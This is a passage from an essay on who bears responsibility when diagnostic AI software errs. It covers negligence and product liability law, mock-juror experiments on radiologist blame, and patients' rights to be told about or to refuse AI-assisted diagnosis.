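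5. So when the algorithm gets a diagnosis wrong, nobody is to blame for the harm.

Matthias thinks that blaming someone anyway would be unjust, and that giving up such machines is unrealistic. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Its developers tuned it to miss almost no cancers, which led to more false alarms. A healthy person who is told she has cancer is harmed, but the developers made the safer trade-off and users knew the program's limits.

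In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because a clinic with such an expert would not need the machine. He was wrong about this, since hospitals now buy diagnostic software for departments with many radiologists, hoping to read scans faster or find more disease. But he was close to a real difficulty, because checking a diagnosis carefully enough to deserve responsibility for it takes up much of the time the software saves.

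### One missed cancer

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a chest CT scan. The software marks nothing, and the radiologist agrees and reports the scan as normal. Fourteen months later she has advanced lung cancer, and a small nodule is visible on the old scan to anyone who knows where to look.

The third premise is the weakest in this case because the radiologist had the scan in front of her and controlled the report, even though she could not control what the software displayed. Whether she is to blame depends on facts that have little to do with how the algorithm works.

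| What an investigation finds | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The nodule was plain, and she had time to look for it | The radiologist |
| The nodule was plain, but the schedule allowed her 15 seconds per scan | Mainly the managers who set the schedule |
| The nodule was faint, and the vendor knew that its software missed nodules behind the heart but left this out of the manual | Mainly the vendor |
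| The nodule was faint, and everyone had tested, disclosed and read with care | Nobody |

Only the last row is a responsibility gap, and it is an old one. Careful radiologists missed faint tumours long before they had software.

The second premise requires too much of the developer. Matthias argues that a statistic about how a machine usually performs does not settle who is responsible when it fails. But doctors often answer for decisions they could justify only with statistics. A physician who prescribes a drug that kills one patient in 10,000 cannot know whether this patient will be the one, and colleagues can still ask whether prescribing it was reasonable. Likewise, a developer who knows that its software misses one cancer in ten, and more in some groups, knows enough to answer for selling it without a warning. Matthias allows that a maker might be at fault for failing to advertise a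 machine's dangers, but treats this as a separate point, when it is most of the question of responsibility for diagnostic software.

His argument also relies on machines that keep learning after delivery. Diagnostic products, however, usually change when the vendor issues an update, which the vendor can test before release.

### Small failures by several people

A version of the gap remains when several people each fall slightly short. Suppose that clinicians would miss 8% of cancers like this woman's even if everyone did their job. The vendor tested the software on too few older women, which adds 4 percentage points. The hospital skipped its local test, which adds another 4, and hurried reading adds 4 more. Together the software and the radiologists now miss 20%. Lapses caused three in five of these misses, but each lapse caused only one in five, and nobody can tell from a single patient's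 scan which lapse was responsible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* links this difficulty to complexity in general, since the more complex a system is, the harder it is to reconstruct what happened and decide who is responsible. The usual response is to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. An article on medical AI lawsuits in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat sets out one such division. The company explains what its system can do, its limits and its known risks. The hospital checks that the system suits its patients, trains staff and follows up. The doctor uses the system for its intended purpose and reports faults. In the missed-cancer example, each of the three lapses would then breach a duty that someone had accepted.

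Responsibility can also come with a role. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while she slept, because she accepted that responsibility when she took command. A hospital could appoint a senior radiologist to answer for its chest CT software in the same way. She would owe patients an explanation for each serious miss and have to make sure somebody fixed the cause, even if she had never seen the scan. This gives the patient someone to ask, without showing that anyone was to blame. The arrangement is fair only if the radiologist can suspend the software or change how the department uses it.

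### The moral crumple zone

A clinician who is responsible for overseeing a diagnostic system but lacks the power to do so may end up taking the blame for everyone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a person in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

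One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the level in the tank that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

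Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that popular accounts blamed only them. Managers had kept the reactor running even though they knew about the clogging filters that started the trouble, and they had told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money. The designers had built a control room that could lead a sensible person to the wrong conclusion.

In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys software that outperforms its doctors. The clinic makes the doctors "controllers" who approve or flag each output. Because reviewing is quicker than diagnosing, it also gives them more patients, and soon they have too little time to do anything but accept the output. When a diagnosis is wrong, the physician's name is on it, and the clinic may escape part of the blame even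 though it designed the workflow. Giorgetti and colleagues conclude that a physician should not bear the whole liability for a decision she shared with software. The rest has to fall on the vendor or the hospital, since the software cannot bear it.

Matthias thinks the machine leaves nobody to blame in cases like these, whereas Elish thinks the people to blame are further away than the operator. Elish's view fits the missed cancer better, because someone was at fault in three of the four versions and the radiologist was mainly at fault in only one. Her case studies cannot show how often hospitals blame the wrong person, but they suggest that investigators who trace an error no further than the clinician who signed should ask what she could have seen in the time she had, and who decided how long that was.

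### Should clinicians own the decision?

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, defended a large role for clinicians in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. They accept that software can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but argue that doctors must remain responsible for what happens next. They define the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows" (quoted in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

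The first of their two main reasons is that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it involves deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines reflect the people whom researchers studied, and many patients, like the 75-year-old with a small lung clot and a fear of bleeding, have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

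Their second reason is about motivation. They think a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences, and that a clinician who expects to see the patient again considers how a bad outcome would affect their relationship.

Accountability does not always motivate clinicians to make better decisions, because its effect depends on what they have at stake. Expecting to face the patient next month is more likely to improve a decision than fearing a lawsuit, which may lead an endocrinologist to order a biopsy she thinks is pointless.

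Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in its outcome. A physician who approves 100 outputs in two hours does not own those decisions in their sense, and a hospital that cites their argument to justify having her sign off has misread it. Their argument also applies only to treatment, so it gives no reason to hold a clinician accountable for a tumour that the software missed and that she could not have seen.

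### Negligence and the standard of care

Medical liability is mostly based on fault. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done.

A recent verdict shows how these parts fit together, without any mention of software. HeadTopics' *Jury Awards $7.8 Million to Family of Oregon Woman* reports that a jury made the award to the family of Wendi Lui in 2026. A breast MRI in 2018 had shown a mass in her lung the size of a small blueberry. A year later it had doubled, and the radiologist still did not recommend further investigation. By the time another radiologist flagged it in 2020, the cancer had reached her lymph nodes. The defence argued that the first radiologist had acted competently. The jury disagreed,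 and also found that earlier detection could have saved Lui, whose original chance of survival was 85% to 90%.

A cancer diagnosis after a clear report does not prove negligence. Relias Media's *Defense Ruling on Appeal for Radiologist Who Reviewed and Reported Imaging Results* describes a woman who told an employee at an imaging company that she had felt a lump. Her paperwork mentioned only pain or soreness, and the radiologist read her mammogram as a routine screening and found nothing suspicious. A year later she had breast cancer, and she died of it. The appeal court dismissed the claim against the radiologist, who had read the images according to accepted practice and had no wider duty to investigate her complaints. The employee knew about the lump, but that information did not reach the radiologist, who needed it. A weakness in diagnostic software may likewise be known to one person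 in the chain but not to another who needs to know about it.

Hindsight makes cases of missed diagnosis hard to judge. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it difficult to excuse a trained reader for missing it. Diagnostic software could make this worse, because if it marked the abnormality at the time, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the original scan with the mark on it.

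### Why the law has favoured customary care

Judges and jurors cannot work out how sepsis should be treated, so courts ask expert witnesses what competent physicians normally do. Relying on custom lets doctors know the rule in advance and protects patients from untested ideas, but it can also shield a whole profession from liability for outdated practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had not given a young woman a pressure test for glaucoma because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The Supreme Court of Washington State still found them negligent, since the test was inexpensive and harmless and could have saved her sight. Such rulings are unusual, although courts in some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do and treat custom only as evidence of that.

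In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how a liability rule based on customary practice would apply to a physician who receives advice from software. Their scenarios differ in whether the software recommends standard or unusual care, whether that advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it.

| Software's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
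|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

Of the four combinations that end in injury, the physician risks liability only in the two where she departed from standard care. A physician who wants to avoid lawsuits can therefore ignore the software whenever it recommends anything unusual. *Radiology Business* likewise concludes that the legally safest use of AI in imaging is to confirm what doctors already do. If a physician ignores unusual advice that would have helped a patient, the patient loses that benefit and probably has no legal claim.

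HealthExec quotes a prediction by Price and colleagues that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before they held physicians liable for rejecting it. MedTech Dive notes that using AI could eventually become part of the standard of care.

The scheme suits treatment better than diagnosis. A chemotherapy drug has a standard dose, and a suspicious nodule has a usual work-up, but no custom determines whether a particular shadow is a tumour. When a radiologist and the software read the same scan differently, the legal question is whether a competent radiologist could have read it as she did. The jury must decide that, and its opinion of the software may affect its decision.

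### What mock jurors decide

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tests the scenarios in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of American adults. Each participant read about a physician treating a patient with ovarian cancer, for whom an AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks, the researchers had 1,356 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

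| | Physician accepted | Physician rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI recommended the unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Participants judged physicians on whether they followed the software's advice as well as on whether they gave standard care. A physician who rejected the software's advice to give an unusual dose, and gave the standard dose instead, scored more than a point lower than one who accepted advice to give the standard dose. She also scored lower than a physician who gave five times the standard dose because the software had recommended it. Averaged over the four groups, following the advice raised the score by about 1.2 points and giving standard care raised it by about 0.7.

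So a physician may not be able to protect herself from liability by ignoring unusual advice. But the participants heard no expert witnesses, and an oncologist's testimony about a fivefold dose would probably have changed some minds. Without an expert to say that the physician fell below the standard of care, a claim may never reach a jury.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the first of two later experiments on diagnosis in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved. Others read that the AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found it, with or without a statement of how often the AI is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities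 for radiologists, study finds* reports the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

With about 130 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. The jump to nearly 75% is too large for that, and the radiologist's mistake was the same in every row. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Another group read that the AI had found the bleed but that half of its alarms are false. They also judged the radiologist less harshly than participants who were given no error rate.

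Telling jurors about error rates is sensible, but sensitivity would be more informative than the 1% figure, which is a false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that are abnormal. If only 1% of patients have a bleed, software that clears every scan also has a false omission rate of 1%, although it detects nothing. Yet the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from one half to one third when they were given this figure. A defence lawyer could win the same sympathy by citing a number that is almost no guide to how hard the bleed was to see.

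In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues reported in *Nature Health* on whether people's judgment of a missed brain bleed depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. The 282 participants considered a case in which the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the emergency team gave a clot-dissolving drug that caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, she read it without the AI and then again with its result. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient in the single-read version, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so in the double-read version.

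The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way for groups of this size. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to fault the radiologist after a single read, but the counts give 41%. With a double read, the share who faulted the radiologist was close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the double read seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the software.

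The benefit of double reading to patients is less clear. The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own assessment first did no better than those who saw the AI's assessment first. A hospital might therefore pay for a second reading that mainly improves its position in court. However, recording the first reading would also help the hospital measure how its readers and software perform separately.

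All these participants decided alone, online, after reading a summary. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, and most claims settle before a trial. But settlements still depend on what lawyers expect a jury to do, and in the experiments, lay people consistently blamed a physician more for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice. That gives clinicians a legal reason to accept outputs they doubt. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that this leads to needless tests and anxiety for patients.

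Courts also see a misleading sample of overrides. Suppose software flags 100 scans, of which 15 show a bleed. A radiologist correctly dismisses 80 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 2 of the real ones. She was right in 98% of her overrides, but only the two patients she harmed can sue. A jury that also learned about the 80 correct overrides could judge more fairly whether her habit of disagreeing with the software was reasonable.

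### The cases that have reached court

Courts have so far given little guidance on wrong diagnoses made by algorithms. The best-documented disputes concern other uses of algorithms. Asharq Al-Awsat describes two American lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Two patients had strokes after injuries to the carotid artery, and at least one claims that the system misreported the instruments' position. TruDi's maker, Acclarent, added AI features in 2021. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says no evidence connects the AI with the injuries.

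On 21 September 2026 a Texas appeal court refused Acclarent's request over blacked-out passages in documents for one of the suits. The ruling did not decide whether the product was defective. In March a federal court in Minnesota had ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that, according to the plaintiffs, helped it stop paying for care. These decisions are procedural, but they may matter a great deal to future patients, because usually only a vendor's own files can show whether it knew about a weakness and left it out of the manual.

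More lawsuits over diagnosis are likely. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four.

### Claims against the maker

A patient can also sue the company that made the software. Product liability concerns whether the product was defective. Strict liability does not require the patient to prove that anyone was careless, so it can provide compensation in some cases where nobody is to blame.

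A single missed cancer is not enough to prove that diagnostic software is defective, because software with a stated sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one cancer in ten. A patient would have a stronger case if the software detected only 60% of cancers in women like her and the vendor had advertised 90% for everyone.

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and removes several obstacles for a patient harmed by software:

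- Software counts as a product, including AI and software that a hospital uses over the internet.
- The maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or that a missing safety update left in place.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or its link to her injury, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely.
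- The maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient on the ground that someone else, such as a radiologist, also made a mistake. It can try to recover part of the money from that person afterwards.

The last rule partly solves the problem of small failures by several people. In the example with three lapses, a patient who sued only the radiologist for negligence could lose, because courts generally ask whether a lapse probably caused the injury, and the radiologist's hurry accounts for only one in five of the missed cancers. Under this rule, a patient who can prove that the software was defective and contributed to her injury can recover full damages from the vendor.

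Under the directive, makers in most EU countries can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor might use Matthias's argument that no one can foresee what a learning system will do. This defence should fail if testing on the right patients would have revealed the weakness, as it would have in most of the failures described so far.

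American patients face more uncertainty, because courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. The rule assumes that the physician can use the warning. A vendor that lists a weakness on page 60 of a manual may have met its duty, leaving a radiologist who never saw that page responsible for the wrong diagnosis.

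### Who pays in the end

Contracts can shift the cost of a wrong diagnosis again. A vendor can cap what it will pay the hospital, require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, or state that its output is only advisory and that a clinician must verify every result. The last term is the most troubling if the vendor also advertises that its product saves time, because verifying every result uses up some of that time.

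Under the EU directive, a contract cannot take away an injured patient's claim against the maker. It can still affect how the maker and the hospital divide the cost of compensation, and a small hospital may have to accept whatever terms a large vendor offers.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Physicians can reasonably object to being expected to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, quoted in *Medical Economics*, compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying them.

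If the physician is immune from liability and the vendor has limited its own, the patient must recover compensation from the hospital or bear the cost herself. A better law would protect a physician who used an approved product as instructed and had no good reason to doubt its output, while giving the patient a claim against the vendor or hospital. New Zealand goes further and compensates patients for many treatment injuries from a public fund, regardless of fault. Even with such a fund, someone still has to find out why the software failed and prevent it from happening again.

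An investigator can do that, and a court can divide the cost fairly, only if the hospital kept the right records. These should include the software version, what it displayed and when, how long the clinician had the case open, and what she thought before she saw the output. Without them, the only evidence left may be the signature on the report, which always points to the clinician.

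## What patients should be told and may refuse

Much of the dispute over disclosure is about whether patients would act on what they are told. The woman whose lung cancer went unnoticed might learn from her lawyer, more than a year later, that software had read her scan. If someone had told her on the day of the scan, she could have asked for another reading or mentioned a symptom that nobody had recorded, or she might have signed one more form without reading it.

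### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care, given with an understanding of what matters to the choice. Before a lung biopsy, for example, the physician discloses what the needle will do, how often it makes a lung collapse, and what could happen if the patient waits instead. The patient understands if he takes this in well enough to weigh it, and his decision is voluntary if nobody pushes him into it. A signed form is weak evidence of disclosure, understanding or voluntariness.

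No clinician can disclose everything, so courts need a test of what patients must be told. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) explains that American states are split about evenly between two tests. Under the first, physicians must disclose what a reasonable physician would customarily disclose. Under the second, they must disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead. The best-known statement of the materiality test is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him.

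To win a lawsuit, a patient must also show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that she, or a prudent person in her place, would have refused the treatment if she had known about the risk. Some states apply the doctrine only to surgery and other invasive procedures. This law fits diagnostic software badly because a program that reads a scan does nothing to the patient's body, and when it misses a cancer, nobody proposes a treatment she could refuse.

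### Notice, consent and a human decision

A patient could be given notice, a right to consent, or a right to a human decision. Notice means she is told that a clinic uses software. A right to consent means she decides whether the clinic uses it on her. A right to a human decision means a person judges her case, whatever the software returned.

A clinic can provide notice, consent or a human decision without providing the other two. A poster in the waiting room gives patients notice but no choice. Someone who agrees to automated retinal screening has given consent, but may have no right to an eye specialist's opinion. A woman whose radiologist reads her scan carefully gets a human decision even if nobody mentions the software. A right to refuse therefore has to be argued for separately from a right to notice.

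### The argument for disclosure

The usual case for a duty to disclose runs as follows:

1. A patient's consent is valid only if she knows what a reasonable person in her position would find material.
2. A reasonable patient would find it material that software influenced her diagnosis.
3. A clinician who recommends treatment on the strength of that diagnosis is asking for her consent.
4. So the clinician must tell her about the software.

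Most of the dispute is over the second premise, and one defence of it appeals to risk. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that even the best opaque systems are vulnerable to cyberattack and systematic bias, and may make assumptions that do not fit the patient's circumstances. He thinks physicians must disclose these risks under certain conditions. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, similarly argues that people of colour should be told when software that probably encodes centuries of unequal care is managing their health.

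Cohen doubts that American courts would accept the premise in most cases. A physician who recommends surgery may draw on a half-remembered lecture, the habits of the doctors she trained with, a recent journal article and her last 30 patients. The law does not require her to list these influences, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If software is another such influence, she need not mention it either.

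He also tries comparisons that favour disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a man chose a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, and two of the urologist's partners operated instead. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that he could sue. If software effectively makes the diagnosis and the physician always accepts it, the software looks more like an undisclosed substitute than like a journal article. In *Moore v. Regents of California*, a physician removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it. A hospital that adopts software to save money, somewhat to the detriment of patients, has a similar conflict of interest.

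Cohen concludes that failing to mention software usually does not breach informed consent law. He thinks a patient has a stronger claim when she asks about the software and the physician misleads her, when the software is opaque or dominates the decision, or when it serves a goal other than her health. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, takes much the same view in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), and notes that there is little case law.

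Whether using the software is comparable to consulting a journal article depends on how clinicians use it. In the eye-tracking study, mammogram readers were much more likely to miss a cancer when the software had missed it than when they read alone. A half-remembered lecture is unlikely to have that effect. But readers who rely too heavily on software rarely know it, so they usually could not follow a rule that requires disclosure only when software dominates the decision.

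### Can surveys settle what is material?

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* that clinicians have no duty to tell patients about software that advises them. Some defenders of disclosure count information as material if it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions. Hatherley replies that in a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He is right that a preference cannot create a duty by itself, and defenders of disclosure also have to show that the preference is reasonable.

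Hatherley argues that avoiding an algorithm that performs better than people is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it. But a patient often has no evidence that the software performs better for people like her. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that patients from groups that were scarce in a model's training or test data may have good reason to doubt it.

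He also objected that people's aversion to algorithms had not been shown to extend to the clinicians who use them. There is now some evidence that it does. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions mentioned that the doctor used AI for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated those doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The differences were a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale, and people may react differently when talking to a doctor they know.

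Other surveys find that most people want to be told. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu cited several in a 2025 *JAMA* article. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI, only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. The 60% figure matches a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 people in December 2022, so attitudes may have changed since.

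People are less united when they have to choose. Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023) asked more than 2,400 Americans whether they would choose a human doctor or an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 53% chose the doctor. The usual comparison is less extreme, between a doctor who uses software and one who doesn't.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 members of patient advisory councils at a New Jersey hospital network and interviews with 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 4.48 that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33 that they should be able to opt out. Agreement that AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions averaged 1.38. All but one of the participants were white and 17 had a degree, so the averages are weak evidence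 about patients in general. Still, the gap between the first two averages is a reason not to assume that patients who want to be told about AI also want the right to refuse it.

Patients also differ over why they would want to know. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said he does not ask a plumber which tools he uses. Another wanted to be told so that he would know the physician's opinion was partly the software's. He seems to have wanted to judge how independent the opinion was, which is a good reason, but a notice saying only that AI was used does little to help him do so.

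### When disclosure does not help

Cohen sees drawbacks in disclosing the software's role whenever there is doubt about whether to do so. Explaining it well enough for the patient to understand takes a lot of time, which has to come from something else. A clinician who isn't trying to make the patient understand could add a true sentence to a form about consulting "supervised and unsupervised machine learning", but the patient would learn almost nothing from it. Each extra item also makes serious risks harder to pick out from trivial ones, and some patients may reject a good recommendation because software had a part in it.

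According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and her co-authors also warn that telling patients about every AI tool is impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust.

Disclosure can also protect hospitals and vendors instead of patients. Suppose a hospital learns that its sepsis alert misses two-thirds of cases and responds by adding a line about AI to its admission paperwork. A feverish patient cannot judge the alert's sensitivity or switch it off, but the hospital now has her signature. Hatherley fears that hospitals and vendors would use disclosure this way, to shield themselves from blame for software they should have fixed or never used. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue for a similar conclusion from the purpose of consent. Consent makes surgery permissible because whether to have the operation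 is the patient's choice. Whether a hospital's equipment works does not depend on her values, so her agreement cannot excuse faulty equipment.

They would therefore establish that the software is safe, effective and fair before asking who should consent to it. A patient can choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before an appointment, but usually neither she nor her physician can choose whether the record system calculates her sepsis risk.

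Stein and colleagues reply that diagnostic software differs from other tools, such as textbooks, because it is often impossible to explain, the evidence for its benefit is uneven, it usually prompts an action, and it reaches clinicians who did not ask for it. They add that patients have clearly said they want to know. The differences are real, but most of them are reasons for the hospital to test the software and train its staff. They justify telling the patient only if she could use the information.

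That is one of the two factors on which Mello and her co-authors base their framework. They ask how much physical harm the tool could cause, and what the patient could do about it if she knew. They consider only tools that a human oversees, but the same factors work for autonomous ones. Stein and colleagues distinguish three levels of involvement: disclosure, which requires nothing of the patient; assent, a simple yes or no; and full informed consent, with a discussion of risks and alternatives. Combining the two schemes gives roughly these answers:

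| Software | Possible harm | What the patient could do | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert in the record | Severe | Very little | General notice, with strict testing by the hospital |
| Scan software that a radiologist reviews | Severe if both miss something | Report a missing fact, ask for another look | Notice with the result |
| Chatbot that takes a history before the visit | Moderate | Ask to speak to a person | Ask for assent |
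| Autonomous retinal screening | Loss of sight if it misses disease | See an eye specialist instead | Explain the error rates and alternatives, and ask for consent |

Telling patients that software read their scan is most useful when they get the result. A clinician can say in ten seconds, "A radiologist and a computer program both read your scan as normal. If the cough continues for three weeks, come back," which gives the patient something to act on. Patients also sometimes have information that the diagnosis needs. The woman with sepsis in Ibrahim and Hudson's example knew that she took beta-blockers, but she could hardly have known that this mattered unless someone had asked.

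Stein and colleagues argue that a clinician who overrides the software need not tell the patient, since patients expect her to make that judgment. This is usually sensible, but the patient should hear how uncertain the diagnosis is. If software flags a cancer, the physician disagrees, and the two judgments together leave a 19% chance of disease, the patient needs to know that chance much more than whether the doubt came from software or a colleague.

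### A threshold is a value judgment

Software can return a fact about a patient, a judgment about what to do, or a mixture of the two. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, is concerned with the mixtures and uses IBM's Watson for Oncology as her example. Hatherley explains that Watson put a longer life ahead of a more comfortable one, while some patients would prefer the opposite. McDougall warns that if such judgments are fixed and hidden, medicine could move back towards doctors deciding for their patients. Hatherley adds the example of DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control. Tighter control increases the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, a risk some patients would rather avoid.

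Setting a diagnostic threshold involves the same kind of judgment. Suppose a 78-year-old man with severe emphysema has a small nodule on his lung scan. The software estimates a 14% chance of cancer. Its developers set the threshold at 10%, so it recommends a biopsy.

By the rule for action thresholds, H ÷ (H + B), a threshold of 10% assumes that the benefit of a biopsy to a sick patient (B) is nine times its harm to a healthy one (H). For this man, a needle is more likely to make the lung collapse, and he has less lung to spare, so suppose the harm is three times the usual. His other illnesses mean that he would gain only half as much from early treatment. His own threshold is

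3 ÷ (3 + 4.5) = 40%.

With a 14% chance of cancer, this patient is better off with another scan in three months than with a biopsy. The software's recommendation is wrong for him even if its estimate is accurate. If his physician says that "the computer recommends a biopsy", he may mistake a developer's guess about the average patient's priorities for a medical finding. She would do better to tell him that the chance of cancer is about one in seven and explain what a biopsy could do to his lungs.

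The default threshold can also be too high for a patient. A 50-year-old woman whose nodule has a 6% chance of being cancer might accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer. If she gives the benefit twice the usual weight, her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 18), or about 5%, and she should have the biopsy. But the software displays nothing, so her physician has no reason to discuss a biopsy with her.

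Hatherley does not think this threatens patients' autonomy, provided the clinician knows which values the software contains and discusses the options with the patient. He points out that textbooks also recommend treatments on the basis of value judgments, and that every physician has thresholds of her own. But his condition is hard to meet, because a physician who sees only "biopsy recommended" may not know that there is a threshold, let alone that it is 10%. She can adjust her own threshold for a man with emphysema, but the software will apply the same threshold to everyone until somebody changes it.

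Changing what the software displays can fix much of this. If it shows the probability for every nodule and the threshold it uses, the physician can have the right conversation with both patients. McDougall wants systems to go further and respond to each patient's goals. Cohen imagines a physician and patient changing the inputs together to see whether the recommendation changes, much as neonatologists and parents already use online calculators to estimate a very premature baby's chances. He doubts that many rushed clinics would have time for this, and wonders whether letting people adjust an algorithm would mainly make them trust it more. It would be realistic to start with a short list of decisions that depend heavily on values, such as biopsies in frail patients.

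Another worry is that an opaque program leaves the physician unable to say why a patient has one disease rather than another. Hatherley convincingly replies that telling the patient the physician used such a program would not supply the missing reason.

### Refusing the software

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which lets a patient refuse a diagnosis made entirely by software, from a strong version, which lets her refuse any diagnosis involving software, even if a physician makes the decision.

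Ploug and Holm base the right to refuse AI diagnosis partly on people's interest in acting on rational concerns about the future. A patient might fear that software will outmatch physicians, that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis, or that AI will come to control important institutions. She only has to explain consistently how society might end up somewhere undesirable, in line with scientific evidence and the judgment of informed people. She does not have to show that AI diagnosis would harm her.

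Hatherley objects that this argument would also support rights that patients don't have. People have had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but they have no general right to be treated outside it. The objection works against the strong version as Ploug and Holm defend it. It is less effective against the weak version, which can rest on a patient's narrower interest in having somebody who can examine her, listen to her and answer for the diagnosis.

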